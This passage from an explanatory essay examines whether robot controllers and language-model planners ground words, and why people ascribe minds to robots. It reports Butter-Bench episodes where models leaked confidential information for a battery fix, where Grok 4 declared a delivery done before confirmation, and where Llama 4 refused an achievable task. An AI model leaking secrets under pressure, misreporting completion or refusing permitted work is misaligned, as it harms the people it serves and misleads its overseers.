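The slope is how much M changes for a tiny change in the state. If the state differs by 2 units and the slope is 0.1 per unit, the estimated change in M is 0.2. The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays about the same across the difference. When Wulff and Cangelosi checked such estimates against full patching on some layers, the correlation was 0.95 for GR00T and 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign. Their layer-by-layer results are therefore much more reliable for GR00T than for π0.5.

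Reversed directions and empty instructions had strong effects. In GR00T, reversed directions had their greatest effect in layers 3, 5 and 7, and the empty instruction had its greatest effect in the late layers. Replacing an object's name with that of something absent had a weak effect, almost the same as replacing it with a synonym.

That last result is weak evidence against the idea that GR00T uses the meaning of nouns, even though "cup" preserves the request and "trombone" makes it impossible. No response to the trombone instruction is correct, as with the nonsense words in LIBERO-PRO, and a controller that carries on with its usual task will stay close to the recorded movement. A counterfactual instruction, naming another object on the table, would have been more informative.

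Reversing a direction often makes a different request that the robot could carry out, such as using the other plate. One would expect a strong effect from a controller that uses "left" and "right" correctly, but also from one that the unfamiliar sentence throws off course, because M only measures distance from the original movement. An arm heading for the requested plate could get the same score as one heading for the wall. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge this, and say that their experiments establish whether and where language influences the action, not whether the controller interprets the language correctly.

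The comparison between kinds of change is also slightly uneven, because Wulff and Cangelosi could reverse directions only in instructions that contained a direction, but could substitute synonyms in nearly all of them. The image alone probably leaves the most undecided in tasks whose instructions mention left or right, so the words may matter more in those tasks.

The study shows that the size of a change in a network's internal states is a poor guide to its effect on the output. Reversing directions barely altered the overall pattern of GR00T's internal states, yet it had some of the largest effects on the output. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the network represents "left" and "right" very similarly because the words appear in similar contexts, and that a small difference between the two representations determines where the arm goes.

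### From influence to understanding

A state must guide action to count as a representation, and patching and similar interventions directly test whether it does. The "low" neurons in π0-FAST and the task patterns in π0.5 pass this test, because changing them changes the robot's behaviour in a specific way that random changes of the same size don't.

Failing such a test is harder to interpret. When Grant and colleagues switched off single features, patterns of activity they had linked to concepts such as "open" or "bowl", success didn't change at all in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. The features might be irrelevant, or several might carry the same information, so removing one makes no difference.

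Understanding requires more than an internal state that influences behavior, and an intervention can test for it only if the researchers also change the scene. They could record the pattern for "milk" during runs in one kitchen, then add it, without any instruction, in other kitchens where the milk is somewhere else. If the arm fetched the milk wherever it was, the pattern would be working as a concept of milk that the robot can use. If the arm reached for the milk's location in the first kitchen, Grant and colleagues would be right about coordinates, and this time the test's design wouldn't have guaranteed that result. None of these three teams reports such an experiment. The owner of a commercial humanoid couldn't run one either without the manufacturer, because owners can't access the robot's internal states.

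## Robots that use language models, and whether a body gives words meaning

Researchers have to decode lists of numbers to find out what a VLA is about to do. A robot that uses a language model as its planner is easier to follow, because it writes down its next step, such as "drive to the kitchen", before it moves. But the model learned the word "kitchen" mostly from text, and it could write the same sentence without a body. In 1980, long before anyone could build such a robot, philosophers were already arguing about whether words would mean anything to it and whether having a body would help.

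### From a request to a movement

The company Andon Labs connected language models to a TurtleBot 4, a wheeled research robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray but no arms (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025, *Butter-Bench*). If someone asks it to take butter to the kitchen, the software passes the request to the model with a written description of the robot and a list of tools. The model writes some reasoning and picks one tool, such as "navigate_to" with a pair of map coordinates. An ordinary navigation program then plans the route and turns the wheels. The software takes photos during the drive and gives them to the model with an updated map, and the model picks its next tool. Other tools turn the robot, check the battery, return it to its dock or send someone a message.

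The language model never calculates a wheel speed. Robots with arms usually need a vision-language-action model (VLA) between the language model and the motors, and Google DeepMind designed Gemini Robotics ER 2 to work with one. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) explains that engineers can give it a VLA, a navigation program or a web search as tools. It calls whichever tools it needs and uses live video to judge whether a step has worked. It outputs only text, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026).

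The same planner can direct quite different bodies. Hansen and Xu used it with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, and to coordinate a humanoid with a two-armed machine. They also tested it with a person, instead of the VLA, controlling the robot remotely. So whatever "pick up" means in this model, it can't depend on having one particular arm. Lorenz (2026), in *Computers as Brains*, objects to building robots this way, with a central program controlling a body that engineers treat as separate from it.

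### The Chinese room inside a robot

The best-known argument that such a machine understands nothing comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he matches the characters by shape to those in the book and passes out the characters it prescribes. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He does everything a computer following the same rules would do, without understanding any Chinese.

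Searle applied the argument to every program that simulates thinking, including SHRDLU, which moved virtual blocks in response to typed English. He accepted that machines can think, because he considered brains to be machines. *Minds, brains, and programs* concludes that "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking", and that a thinking machine would need causal powers equivalent to a brain's.

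Researchers at Yale answered Searle's Chinese room argument with the "robot reply". If engineers put the computer in a robot with a television camera and limbs, it could look at things, walk about and hammer nails, and its symbols would be connected to the world. Searle responded that this reply gives up the claim he was attacking, because it admits that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He also imagined putting the man from the Chinese room inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out drive the motors, but he doesn't know which, so he can send the robot to the kitchen without knowing that there is a kitchen.

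The second answer fits the TurtleBot well. Its photos reach the model as numbers, and a man could do the model's arithmetic by hand without learning that the photos showed butter. Searle is right that adding a camera doesn't by itself produce understanding. But the man is doing the processor chip's job. Nobody claims that the chip understands, and the question is whether the whole robot does.

When critics said that the original room as a whole understood Chinese, Searle had the man memorise the rulebook, so that the whole system was inside him, and said that he still understood no Chinese. That answer is less convincing for a robot. To contain the whole system, the man would also have to take over the camera and the wheels. If he could see through the camera while using the symbols, he could probably work out which one went with the butter.

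The thought experiment also relies on imagining what the man is aware of, so it is mainly about conscious understanding. It can't show whether a robot will use the word "butter" to act correctly when somebody moves the butter.

### Learning from a dictionary

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could mean anything without a person to interpret them, leaving aside whether the machine understood them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more unknown words, so the learner never connects a word to the thing it refers to, such as a horse or a house.

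Harnad proposed connecting some of the symbols to the senses. An "iconic" representation preserves the pattern that an object makes on the sensors, and a "categorical" one keeps only the features that distinguish, say, horses from other things. Once a machine can recognise horses and stripes, it can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise a zebra the first time it detects one. Harnad expected neural networks to learn the categories and a symbolic program to combine them.

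Robots with current models have much of what he asked for. Developers train many of these models on pictures with captions, so the models form similar internal representations of a photo of a dog and the word "dog". A robot can therefore look for an object it knows only from a description, which the learner with the dictionary could never do. But it may still fail to act on that connection, like the VLAs that fetched ketchup when asked for milk.

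Coelho Mollo and Millière think that Harnad's solution stops too early. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. The examples here are for a robot carrying butter:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing itself | "Butter" and the butter on the tray |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations | "Butter" and stored images of butter |
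| Relational | Other words | "Butter", "milk" and "keep cold" |
| Communicative | What two speakers have agreed on | Checking which butter somebody meant |
| Epistemic | Stored facts | A database entry about butter |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. A stored image of butter is another representation, so a theory still has to explain what makes it an image *of butter*.

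An imaginary implant, the sensorigraph, serves as an illustration. It records everything that millions of people perceive and do from birth, and engineers train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of kicking, yet it would only ever have dealt with recordings, much as a language model has only dealt with text. The example shows that sensory links are not enough to give words meaning, but it can't show what acting would add, because the network never acts during its training. The TurtleBot does act, and when it drives up to the wrong bag, that mistake affects what its next photo shows.

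### How training could connect a word to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something, and training or evolution must have kept the state because carrying that information was useful. These are close to the conditions that Dretske and Millikan set for representation.

Text can satisfy the first condition, because people who write about butter have usually come across it. The way people use words also reflects facts about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the numerical screen codes for some colour words. It then did well at producing the codes for other colours. The model had learned from text how colours relate to one another, and a few examples were enough for it to match those relations to the codes.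 A robot's camera could supply such examples for "left" and "right", whose relation to each other would look the same in text if everybody swapped the two words.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to fine-tuning. Developers train chatbots to give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how the world is, so this training favours states that carry true information. If that is right, a language model's word "butter" can refer to butter before anyone gives the model a robot. In a summary of their argument written after the final version appeared in 2026, they add that a language model "bolted onto a robotic body" doesn't gain any new ability to refer just because another part of the system moves around. The TurtleBot fits this description closely, because its models were already fully trained and driving around the office didn't change their weights.

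Cojocariu (2026), a master's student in Bucharest, objects in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that the link to the world belongs to the people who rate a model's answers. A frog whose fly detector fails goes hungry, whereas a language model's training only registers whether people approved of some text. Cojocariu also claims that real grounding is a matter of lived experience, which no test using language could detect, but the objection about raters doesn't depend on this claim.

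This argument has less force for some robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière now consider vision-language-action models (VLAs) among the most interesting cases, because training can keep a VLA's internal states because they help the robot bring about results in the world. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, which learned partly from its own attempts at folding laundry, fits this description. People labelled the attempts, but the labels depended on what happened to the laundry, so leaving a shirt in a heap counted as a failure. A VLA that has only imitated recordings fits less well, because its training rewards it for matching the operator's movements without testing whether its own movements would have completed the task, such as putting a sponge in a bowl.

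A reader's comment under the 2026 summary objects that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour, so by these conditions a joint controller might have grounded states too. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they say that having grounded states doesn't require understanding or a mind. But then showing that a robot has grounded states would establish rather little about it, since a joint controller's "angle" could be grounded without the controller understanding what an arm is for.

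### Passing the butter

Butter-Bench measures what language models can do with a robot's tools. Sharrock and colleagues gave six models six tasks in an office, and ran each model five times on each task. Three people then did the tasks by remote control, using the same tools through a web page. They didn't know the tasks or the layout in advance. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
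|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Identify butter bag | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Notice absence | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for pickup | 67 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan route | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole delivery | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 95 | 40 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 23 | 7 |

Each model had 30 runs, and the top two differ by only one run, so the ranking means little, but the gap between the models and the people is much too large to be due to chance.

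The task most relevant to meaning tested whether the robot would notice that someone was missing. A person asked the robot to bring them the butter but had left the desk where the map showed them. To pass, the robot had to notice this and either ask where they were or keep looking. No model did so in any of its five runs, while the people who took the test always did. Sharrock and colleagues attribute the failure to poor social awareness. The models may also have been using "me" as the name of a point on the map. If so, they made the same mistake as a robot vacuum that drives to where its dock used to be.

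Grok 4 had similar trouble with the word "delivered". It sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and started docking six seconds later, before anyone could have confirmed taking the butter off the tray. People also did worst on this task, so the instructions may have been unclear. The paper gives their success rate as 67%, but as 50% in one passage.

A success can also be less impressive than it looks. GPT-5 identified the bag with the butter from a sticker about chilling perishables. A model can learn the connection between butter and chilling from text, so it needed the camera only to read the sticker and see which bag it was on. Unlabelled butter among similar objects would better test whether the model could recognise butter. The researchers judged that Claude Opus 4.1's 60% for planning a route was mostly luck. This task limited each drive to four metres, and the models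 kept choosing points in a straight line through walls. After enough failed attempts, the robot sometimes drifted round the corner.

The models learned what kind of body the robot had from their prompts rather than from controlling it. In early runs, the robot tried to drive down stairs until the researchers wrote in the prompt that it had wheels. It then tried to avoid stairs, but it often failed to recognise them, and once it drove off the edge while moving closer to photograph the stairs and warn people about them. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, although the researchers had explained in the prompt that people would put things on its tray.

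Google trained Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 for robot tasks, yet it scored below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Google doesn't say which Gemini 2.5 model it built ER 1.5 from, and ER 1.5's speed suggests it was the smaller Flash version. All six models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. In the mirror tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra corrected its movements after bumping into a reflection, which suggests that newer models learn more from what happens when they act.

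### Judging progress and expecting objects to last

A planner that watches for results has to recognize them. If the step is "tighten the light bulb", it should move on only when the bulb is tight. Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 by having it sort video frames into five bands of progress, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, whereas guessing would be right 20% of the time if the bands were equally common. The figure doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones, such as classing an untouched bulb as nearly tight.

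ER 2 did better at finding the moment when something happens, with an accuracy of 91.3% and an average error of 0.96 seconds. How much that error matters depends on the job. If coffee flows at 50 ml per second, stopping 0.96 seconds late adds 48 ml to the cup. Google DeepMind ran these tests itself, and it tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work. Still, a model that must check in a video whether a light bulb is "tight" before it continues uses the word under much stricter conditions than one that only has to write a plausible sentence about light bulbs.

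Robots also need basic expectations about how physical objects behave. Psychologists test for such expectations in babies, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for AI models with 1,416 computer-generated videos. The videos test whether a model expects hidden objects to continue to exist, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another.

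The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either carries straight on or changes course. The ball can carry straight on only if there is no brick, and can change course only if there is one, so a model can't succeed just by learning that one movement looks odd. The researchers asked chatbot-style models whether each video was plausible. For models trained to predict video, they measured the prediction error and treated a larger error as more surprise.

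Guessing would score 50%. On the main set, people scored 96.4%, Meta's video-prediction model V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6%. The models' scores are their best from several settings and the people's score comes from a majority vote of three, which raises both. On a separate set that each model attempted only once, V-JEPA 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 56% and people scored 92.4%.

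The first V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the simple scenes in an earlier version of the test, but only 53.8% on the new videos, which have realistic backgrounds, moving cameras and longer periods when objects are out of sight. That is a reason to distrust high scores on such scenes. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has no idea that hidden objects persist, because some of the models could process only 16 frames at a time and may have lost track of the object before it was due to reappear.

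These scores are also for models from 2025 or earlier, and those models watched scenes without acting in them. A robotaxi's tracker can keep an entry for a cyclist behind a van because a programmer wrote that rule, whether or not any network in the car has learned that a hidden cyclist still exists. For a household robot with a trained controller, a more useful test would be to hide a mug behind a box, wait, and see where the robot reaches.

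### What a robot's talk about its feelings shows

While Andon Labs was developing Butter-Bench, the robot's battery ran low and its dock stopped working. The software kept sending Claude Sonnet 3.5 the same instruction to dock. The model's first replies reported a 19% charge and a docking timeout, and suggested that someone check the dock. By about the twentieth attempt, its output stated in capitals that the system had achieved consciousness and chosen chaos. The model then generated therapy notes on the robot's "docking anxiety", a musical about failing to dock, and reviews of the musical.

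Much of this has an obvious source in the model's training text, which includes many stories about frightened robots. One line adapts the computer HAL's refusal in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the musical borrows a tune from *Cats*. In an even clearer case, someone told Gemini 2.5 Pro to "pass the butter", and it quoted the despairing butter robot from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, added that it was not that robot, and didn't do the task.

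Sonnet's messages also accurately reported that the charge was 19%, because a tool had measured the battery and given the model the number. If the battery had been at 60%, the message would presumably have said so. Nobody has shown that "docking anxiety" depended on anything in the same way. The messages did get wilder as the failures mounted, but the repetition alone might explain that. Researchers could test this by giving the same model a printing job that fails 25 times. If its messages became just as dramatic, the drama would have little to do with needing charge. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode with newer models, though Claude Sonnet 4 used more capitals and emojis after each failure.

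A robot's statement that it is afraid of stairs is informative only if some internal state produces both the statement and behaviour that fits it. The behaviour is easier to check. The robot should avoid stairs even when nobody has mentioned fear, and accept a longer route to do so. Researchers could also fine-tune a copy of the model to say that it loves stairs. If the copy said this but still took the longer route, its statements would be a poor guide to what controlled its movement.

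Researchers could look for the internal state with activation patching. They would copy activations from runs near the stairs into a run on a flat floor, leave the text and images unchanged, and ask the robot how it was doing. If it reported fear and began to avoid the path ahead, and activations copied from other runs had neither effect, its report would reflect something inside it. The same method could test a robot's statement that it wants to stop. It couldn't test a robot's claim that its arm hurts if no signal from the arm reaches the language model, which an engineer can check in the wiring and code.

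Sharrock and colleagues put the models under pressure by letting the robot's battery run low, making the charger appear broken, and offering to fix it in return for confidential information from a laptop screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen. GPT-5 refused to share what was on it but gave the laptop's exact location. Neither response shows that a model wanted to be charged, because the researchers report no comparison with a fully charged robot. They also suspect that Claude did not identify the document as confidential.

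Even a report that passed all these tests would show only that the robot had a state that works like fear, not that it felt anything. A denial is no better evidence, because a manufacturer can train a receptionist robot to tell visitors that it has no feelings, whether or not that is true.

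## Why people see wants and minds in robots

People can think a robot is afraid even if it never talks about fear. Owners name their robot vacuums, and some call the machine upset when it gets stuck under the furniture. Psychologists use the term mind attribution for ascribing mental states to something, whether or not it has them, and one of the first experiments on it used pieces of cardboard.

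### Motives for moving shapes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed undergraduate women a film about two and a half minutes long. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens like a door. They made the film by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures.

The 34 women in the first group were asked only to write down what happened in the film. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the shapes' movements as the actions of living beings, usually people, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical version, a man fights a rival over a woman, chases her around a room, and smashes the walls when the couple escape.

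A second group of 36 viewers was told to treat the shapes as people, and their answers agreed closely on the shapes' motives. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive or domineering, and 33 said that the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. Because of the instructions, these answers can't show how readily viewers see minds in shapes.

Heider and Simmel traced these answers to particular movements. When one shape hits another suddenly, viewers see a fight. The small triangle and the disc arrive, move about and leave together, so viewers take them for allies. A third group, of 44, watched the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, although they were asked what kind of person each shape was, which encouraged such descriptions. But their stories varied much more than those about the original film. In one, the large triangle is a prisoner who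 escapes execution, and in another two parents quarrel over a child. The shapes and their paths were the same, so much of the earlier agreement must have come from the order and direction of events.

Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film had some basis for seeing a chase, because the people who moved the cardboard had one in mind. Heider and Simmel also use words such as "fights" and "chases" to describe the scenes, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. The story summarizes the film well, but we can't use it to predict what the triangle would do if somebody left the door open, because the cardboard does nothing unless a person moves it. A robot vacuum also starts, turns and chases dust without a face or a voice, but unlike the triangle, it may respond to the open door.

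### Agency and experience

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) used an online survey to investigate what kinds of mind people see in 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dog, an adult woman, God and Kismet, a research robot with a mechanical face. A respondent chose one question, such as which character is more capable of feeling pain, and answered it for all 78 possible pairs on a five-point scale. Eighteen questions were about mental capacities and six were about personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. The analysis used 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, whose average age was 30.

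The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters, and found two groups. They called one "experience", which includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and the other "agency", which includes self-control, memory and planning. Kismet's ratings were low for experience and moderate for agency, while God's were low for experience and high for agency.

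Desire belonged partly to both groups, experience and agency. The survey defined it as being capable of "longing or hoping for things", and its ratings correlated at 0.76 with experience and 0.64 with agency, according to the supplement by Gray and colleagues. For planning, defined as making plans and working toward a goal, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.82. So a person who says a robot wants to reach its dock may only mean that it is working toward a goal. If asked whether the robot longs for the dock, many respondents would presumably have said no.

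Kismet's moderate score shows only how people ranked the robot relative to characters such as frogs and babies, because every question compared two characters. People could rank Kismet above a frog for planning without believing that it plans. They also judged it from just a picture and a short text, and the text was not neutral, since it described Kismet as perceiving social signals and giving "his own signals" in return.

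People also thought that characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (correlation 0.82), and they found it more painful to harm characters with more experience (0.85). These patterns are rough, since there were only 13 characters. They suggest that people would be readier to blame a robot like Kismet than to pity it, but people who watch a robot come to harm sometimes react quite differently.

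### A colonel and a mine-clearing robot

The United States military once tested a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stepping on them. Each explosion blew off a leg, and the robot dragged itself forward on the rest. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane.

The robot was meant to lose legs as it worked. It had no face or voice, but it moved like an injured animal that refuses to give up, and the colonel reacted to that movement much as the students had reacted to the triangles. A wheeled robot that lost the same number of parts and stopped might have got no sympathy.

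*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022), a review of 155 empirical studies, found that people's tendency to attribute mental states to a robot depends on the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity, and on the observer's age and motivation. People generally attribute mental states more to robots than to computers, and more to humans than to robots, though this pattern seems to depend on whether the machine interacts socially.

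*The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) describes an experiment in which observers were more likely to choose an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires when a motorised wheelchair reacted to events than when it repeated a regular movement. To study the effect of appearance, other researchers changed a picture of a human face into a robot's in small steps and asked people how much each version looked as if it had a mind.

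People's reactions to a robot also depend on who they believe is controlling it. In studies of attention that Datteri discusses, a robotic face's gaze had a stronger effect on participants when the researchers told them that a person was controlling it. This reaction is appropriate if the statement is true, because a person's mind is then directing the robot. But the owner of a home robot that switches between its own controller and a remote operator may not know when the reaction is appropriate.

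The review by Thellman and colleagues also found conflicts between studies that ask people what they think and studies that measure behaviour or brain activity. Datteri describes a brain-imaging study in which people played rock, paper, scissors against a human, a small humanoid robot and a random number generator. The players were told that the robot had a strategy for winning. Two brain areas associated with thinking about other people's minds responded only to the human opponent, although later studies have partly revised this result. People can therefore call a robot clever or sneaky while their brains respond to it differently than to a person.

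### The InStance Test

The InStance Test, which Marchesi and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures whether people prefer mental or mechanical descriptions of a robot. As Datteri explains, it has 34 invented scenes with iCub, a humanoid research robot, each shown in three photographs. A slider below the photographs has a mental description at one end and a mechanical one at the other. In one scene, iCub is playing cards with a person. When the person looks away, iCub leans towards their cards and then sits back. The mental description is "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards", and the mechanical one is "iCub was unbalanced for a moment".

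The software converts each answer to a number from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental) and averages them. In the original study, answers leaned somewhat towards the mechanical descriptions, but people also chose many mental ones. Very different answers can produce the same average. For example, someone who puts every slider at 41 seems undecided about iCub, but gets the same score as someone with a definite view of each scene who fully accepts the mental description in 14 scenes and fully rejects it in the other 20.

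It is also unclear whether all the mechanical descriptions are free of mental content. In another scene, a girl points at a ball and iCub gives it to her. People choose between "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball" and "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements". Datteri objects that to track a hand, a robot needs an internal state that represents the hand and changes as the hand moves. A person who picks the second description may therefore still be attributing a representation to iCub, though not an understanding of what the girl wants.

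The photographs leave out most of the movement, which is what mattered to the people watching the triangles. The test is better for comparing groups of people, or the same people before and after they meet a robot, than for finding out what someone thinks of their own robot vacuum.

### What people mean by "it wants"

A high score doesn't show that anyone thinks iCub really wanted to cheat. Researchers often say that people can attribute mental states to a robot without taking any position on whether those states are real. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, finds this puzzling. He defines attributing a desire to a robot as believing that the robot has that desire, and it is hard to believe this without believing that the desire exists. But people can *say* that a robot wants something while believing something else. Here are the attitudes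 he distinguishes, applied to an owner who says "the vacuum wants to get to its dock":

| Attitude | What the owner thinks |
|---|---|
| Realist | The vacuum really has this desire |
| Eliminativist | The vacuum has no desires |
| Reductionist | The vacuum is in a physical or computational state, such as docking mode, that makes the sentence reasonable |
| Fictionalist | The vacuum has this desire in a story or game |
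| Agnostic | Nothing either way about whether the vacuum has desires |
| Instrumentalist | It is useful to assume the desire in order to predict the vacuum |

Datteri treats the last attitude as a decision rather than a belief, so an owner can combine it with any of the others. An engineer who thinks that robot vacuums have no desires can still assume that one wants something when working out where it has gone.

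Whether the realist and the reductionist disagree also depends on what a desire is. If a desire is only a disposition to act, then the docking mode may be a desire, and the two owners agree about everything going on in the vacuum. They disagree only if the realist thinks the vacuum also feels something.

Many writers on robots go further and claim that people are fooled, at least for a moment or below the level of awareness, into believing that some machines have feelings. The colonel's reaction doesn't prove this, because the colonel may have found the robot's struggle unbearable to watch without believing that the robot was in pain. People respond to novels in much the same way. Readers can cry over Anna Karenina and be frightened for her without believing that she existed.

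Defenders of the claim can reply that a robot, unlike a character in a novel, is physically present and responds to people, though a puppet is physically present too. They also point to people who feel guilty about putting a robot back in its box, or who move it out of the room before undressing. The second example is weak, because people have good reason to move a device with a camera out of the bedroom whatever they think about its mind. Guilt is better evidence, but a child can also feel guilty about leaving a teddy bear in the rain. Finding that people's brains or heart rates respond alike to a suffering robot and a suffering person wouldn't support the claim, since a good film might have the same effect.

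A more informative test would be whether people help a robot when it is out of sight and helping takes money or effort. Suppose an owner on holiday gets a message that the vacuum is stuck under the bed with an empty battery. Very few owners would fly home or pay a neighbour to free it that night, though many would do so for a dog. Until someone finds people who go this far for a robot they think is suffering, there is little reason to think many people falsely believe that robots have feelings.

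These emotional reactions can still cause harm. A lonely person can become dependent on a companion robot, or trust it with private information, while knowing that it feels nothing. A warning label that says "this robot has no feelings" might therefore do little to protect them.

### Asking people directly

Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, asked people outright. Their pilot study used answers from 66 Swedish speakers, half of them students or nearly so, whom the researchers recruited by convenience. Participants chose between statements that today's robots have thoughts and intentions, that they lack genuine ones, and that the participant didn't know. They then answered the same question about what robots could have in principle, including future robots. These are the results in per cent:

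| | Have or can have them | Don't know | Lack or cannot have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's robots | 4.5 | 24.2 | 71.2 |
| Robots in principle | 18.2 | 30.3 | 51.5 |

Only three people thought today's robots have thoughts and intentions. Those who denied it often explained that robots are programmed, or lack a biological basis or consciousness. Nearly a quarter chose "I don't know", an option earlier yes-or-no surveys didn't include.

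The researchers also tested how firmly people held their views on robots in principle. Participants answered the question again after rating 15 statements such as "Thinking requires a nervous system" and "Insects can think", and 60 of the 66 gave the same answer. Thellman and colleagues suggest that these views may be settled beliefs rather than assumptions that people adopt for a purpose. But participants may also have repeated the answer they gave a few minutes earlier to be consistent.

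The questions were about robots in general, so one participant may have been thinking of a robot lawnmower and another of a humanoid. The questions also covered thoughts and intentions, but not desires or feelings. The study didn't record how the same people talk when a robot is in front of them. Datteri mentions that someone may spontaneously describe a robot in mental terms and then deny on reflection that it has a mind. Researchers could measure this difference by recording owners' remarks about their robot vacuums for a week and then giving those owners the questionnaire.

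### Whether people expect robots to be rational

Even a perfect record of the wants and beliefs people ascribe to a robot wouldn't show what they expect it to do. Datteri argues that researchers have neglected this point. Dennett's intentional stance requires an observer to assume that the system acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. The InStance Test and similar questionnaires cover the beliefs and desires but not this assumption.

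People can ascribe desires and beliefs to a robot vacuum without expecting it to be rational. Suppose two owners agree that their vacuum wants to recharge and believes the dock is in the kitchen. Both predict that it will head for the kitchen. One expects it to do whatever makes most sense given that desire and belief, while the other has noticed that it regularly turns towards the room where it believes the dock is.

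The two owners would make different predictions about the taped-dock test described earlier. The first may expect the vacuum to notice that it isn't charging and look for another dock, while the second expects it to keep going back to the kitchen. If the vacuum runs a simple docking routine, the second owner will be right, even though both talk about its wants in the same words.

Psychologists already have a test for expectations of rationality, which they developed with babies. Datteri describes a 1995 experiment in which one group of 12-month-olds repeatedly watched a ball curve around an obstacle to a spot on the other side. Another group saw the ball take the same path with the obstacle behind it, so the detour served no purpose. The researchers then removed the obstacle. Babies in the first group were more surprised when the ball took the familiar curved path than when it went straight,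 which suggests that they expected it to take the shortest available route.

Researchers could adapt this for robot owners by showing them a video of a vacuum driving round a chair to its dock, then taking the chair away and asking them to draw the route it will take next. An owner who draws a straight line expects the vacuum to take the shortest route, while one who draws the same curve expects it to repeat its earlier route out of habit. The researchers could then run the vacuum to see who is right. If its map still contains the chair, it may well drive round the space where the chair was.

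### When mental talk predicts a robot and when it misleads

Thellman and Ziemke have argued that whether a person believes a robot's mental states are real doesn't seem to matter for predicting what it will do. Datteri points out that they base this on a lack of evidence, which is also a good reason to test the claim. For everyday purposes, Thellman and Ziemke are probably right about a robot vacuum returning to its dock, since someone who believes it has desires and an engineer who thinks it has none will look for it in the same place.

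Describing a robot in mental terms can lead to useful action. In one of Datteri's examples, a vacuum with a low battery heads for the kitchen, and its owner remembers leaving a bin in front of the dock and moves it so that the vacuum can recharge. Thinking "it wants to charge, and the bin is in its way" is quicker than thinking about voltage thresholds, and it works because the program keeps steering the vacuum towards the dock when circumstances change.

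Predicting what a robot will do from what it seems to want can fail if the robot hasn't detected something obvious to the observer. A pedestrian who steps in front of a robotaxi may think that it doesn't want to hurt anyone. That could describe fairly accurately how the planner scores its routes, but it won't help her if the car's sensors miss her. People are used to judging what other people can see from where their eyes point, but a robot's sensors may face in every direction or fail to detect a glass door. Thellman and Ziemke noted in 2020 that nobody had studied how well people predict robots' behavior by working out what the robots perceive, and began to study it themselves.

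People may ascribe the wrong goal to a trained arm, because they naturally assume that a VLA asked for the milk is trying to get the milk. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, π0.5 usually fetched the grocery it had practised with rather than the one it was asked for. An observer who had watched its earlier runs and expected a habit would have predicted its behaviour far better than one who relied on the instruction.

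The features that make people see a mind in a robot are often a poor guide to how it is controlled. A warehouse vehicle that plans a new route around every obstacle may look like a moving shelf, while a reception robot with eyes and a pleasant voice may lead visitors along a fixed path. An observer will learn more about what each robot is trying to do by putting an obstacle in its way than by looking at its appearance.

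## Injuries by robots, and the question of self-preservation

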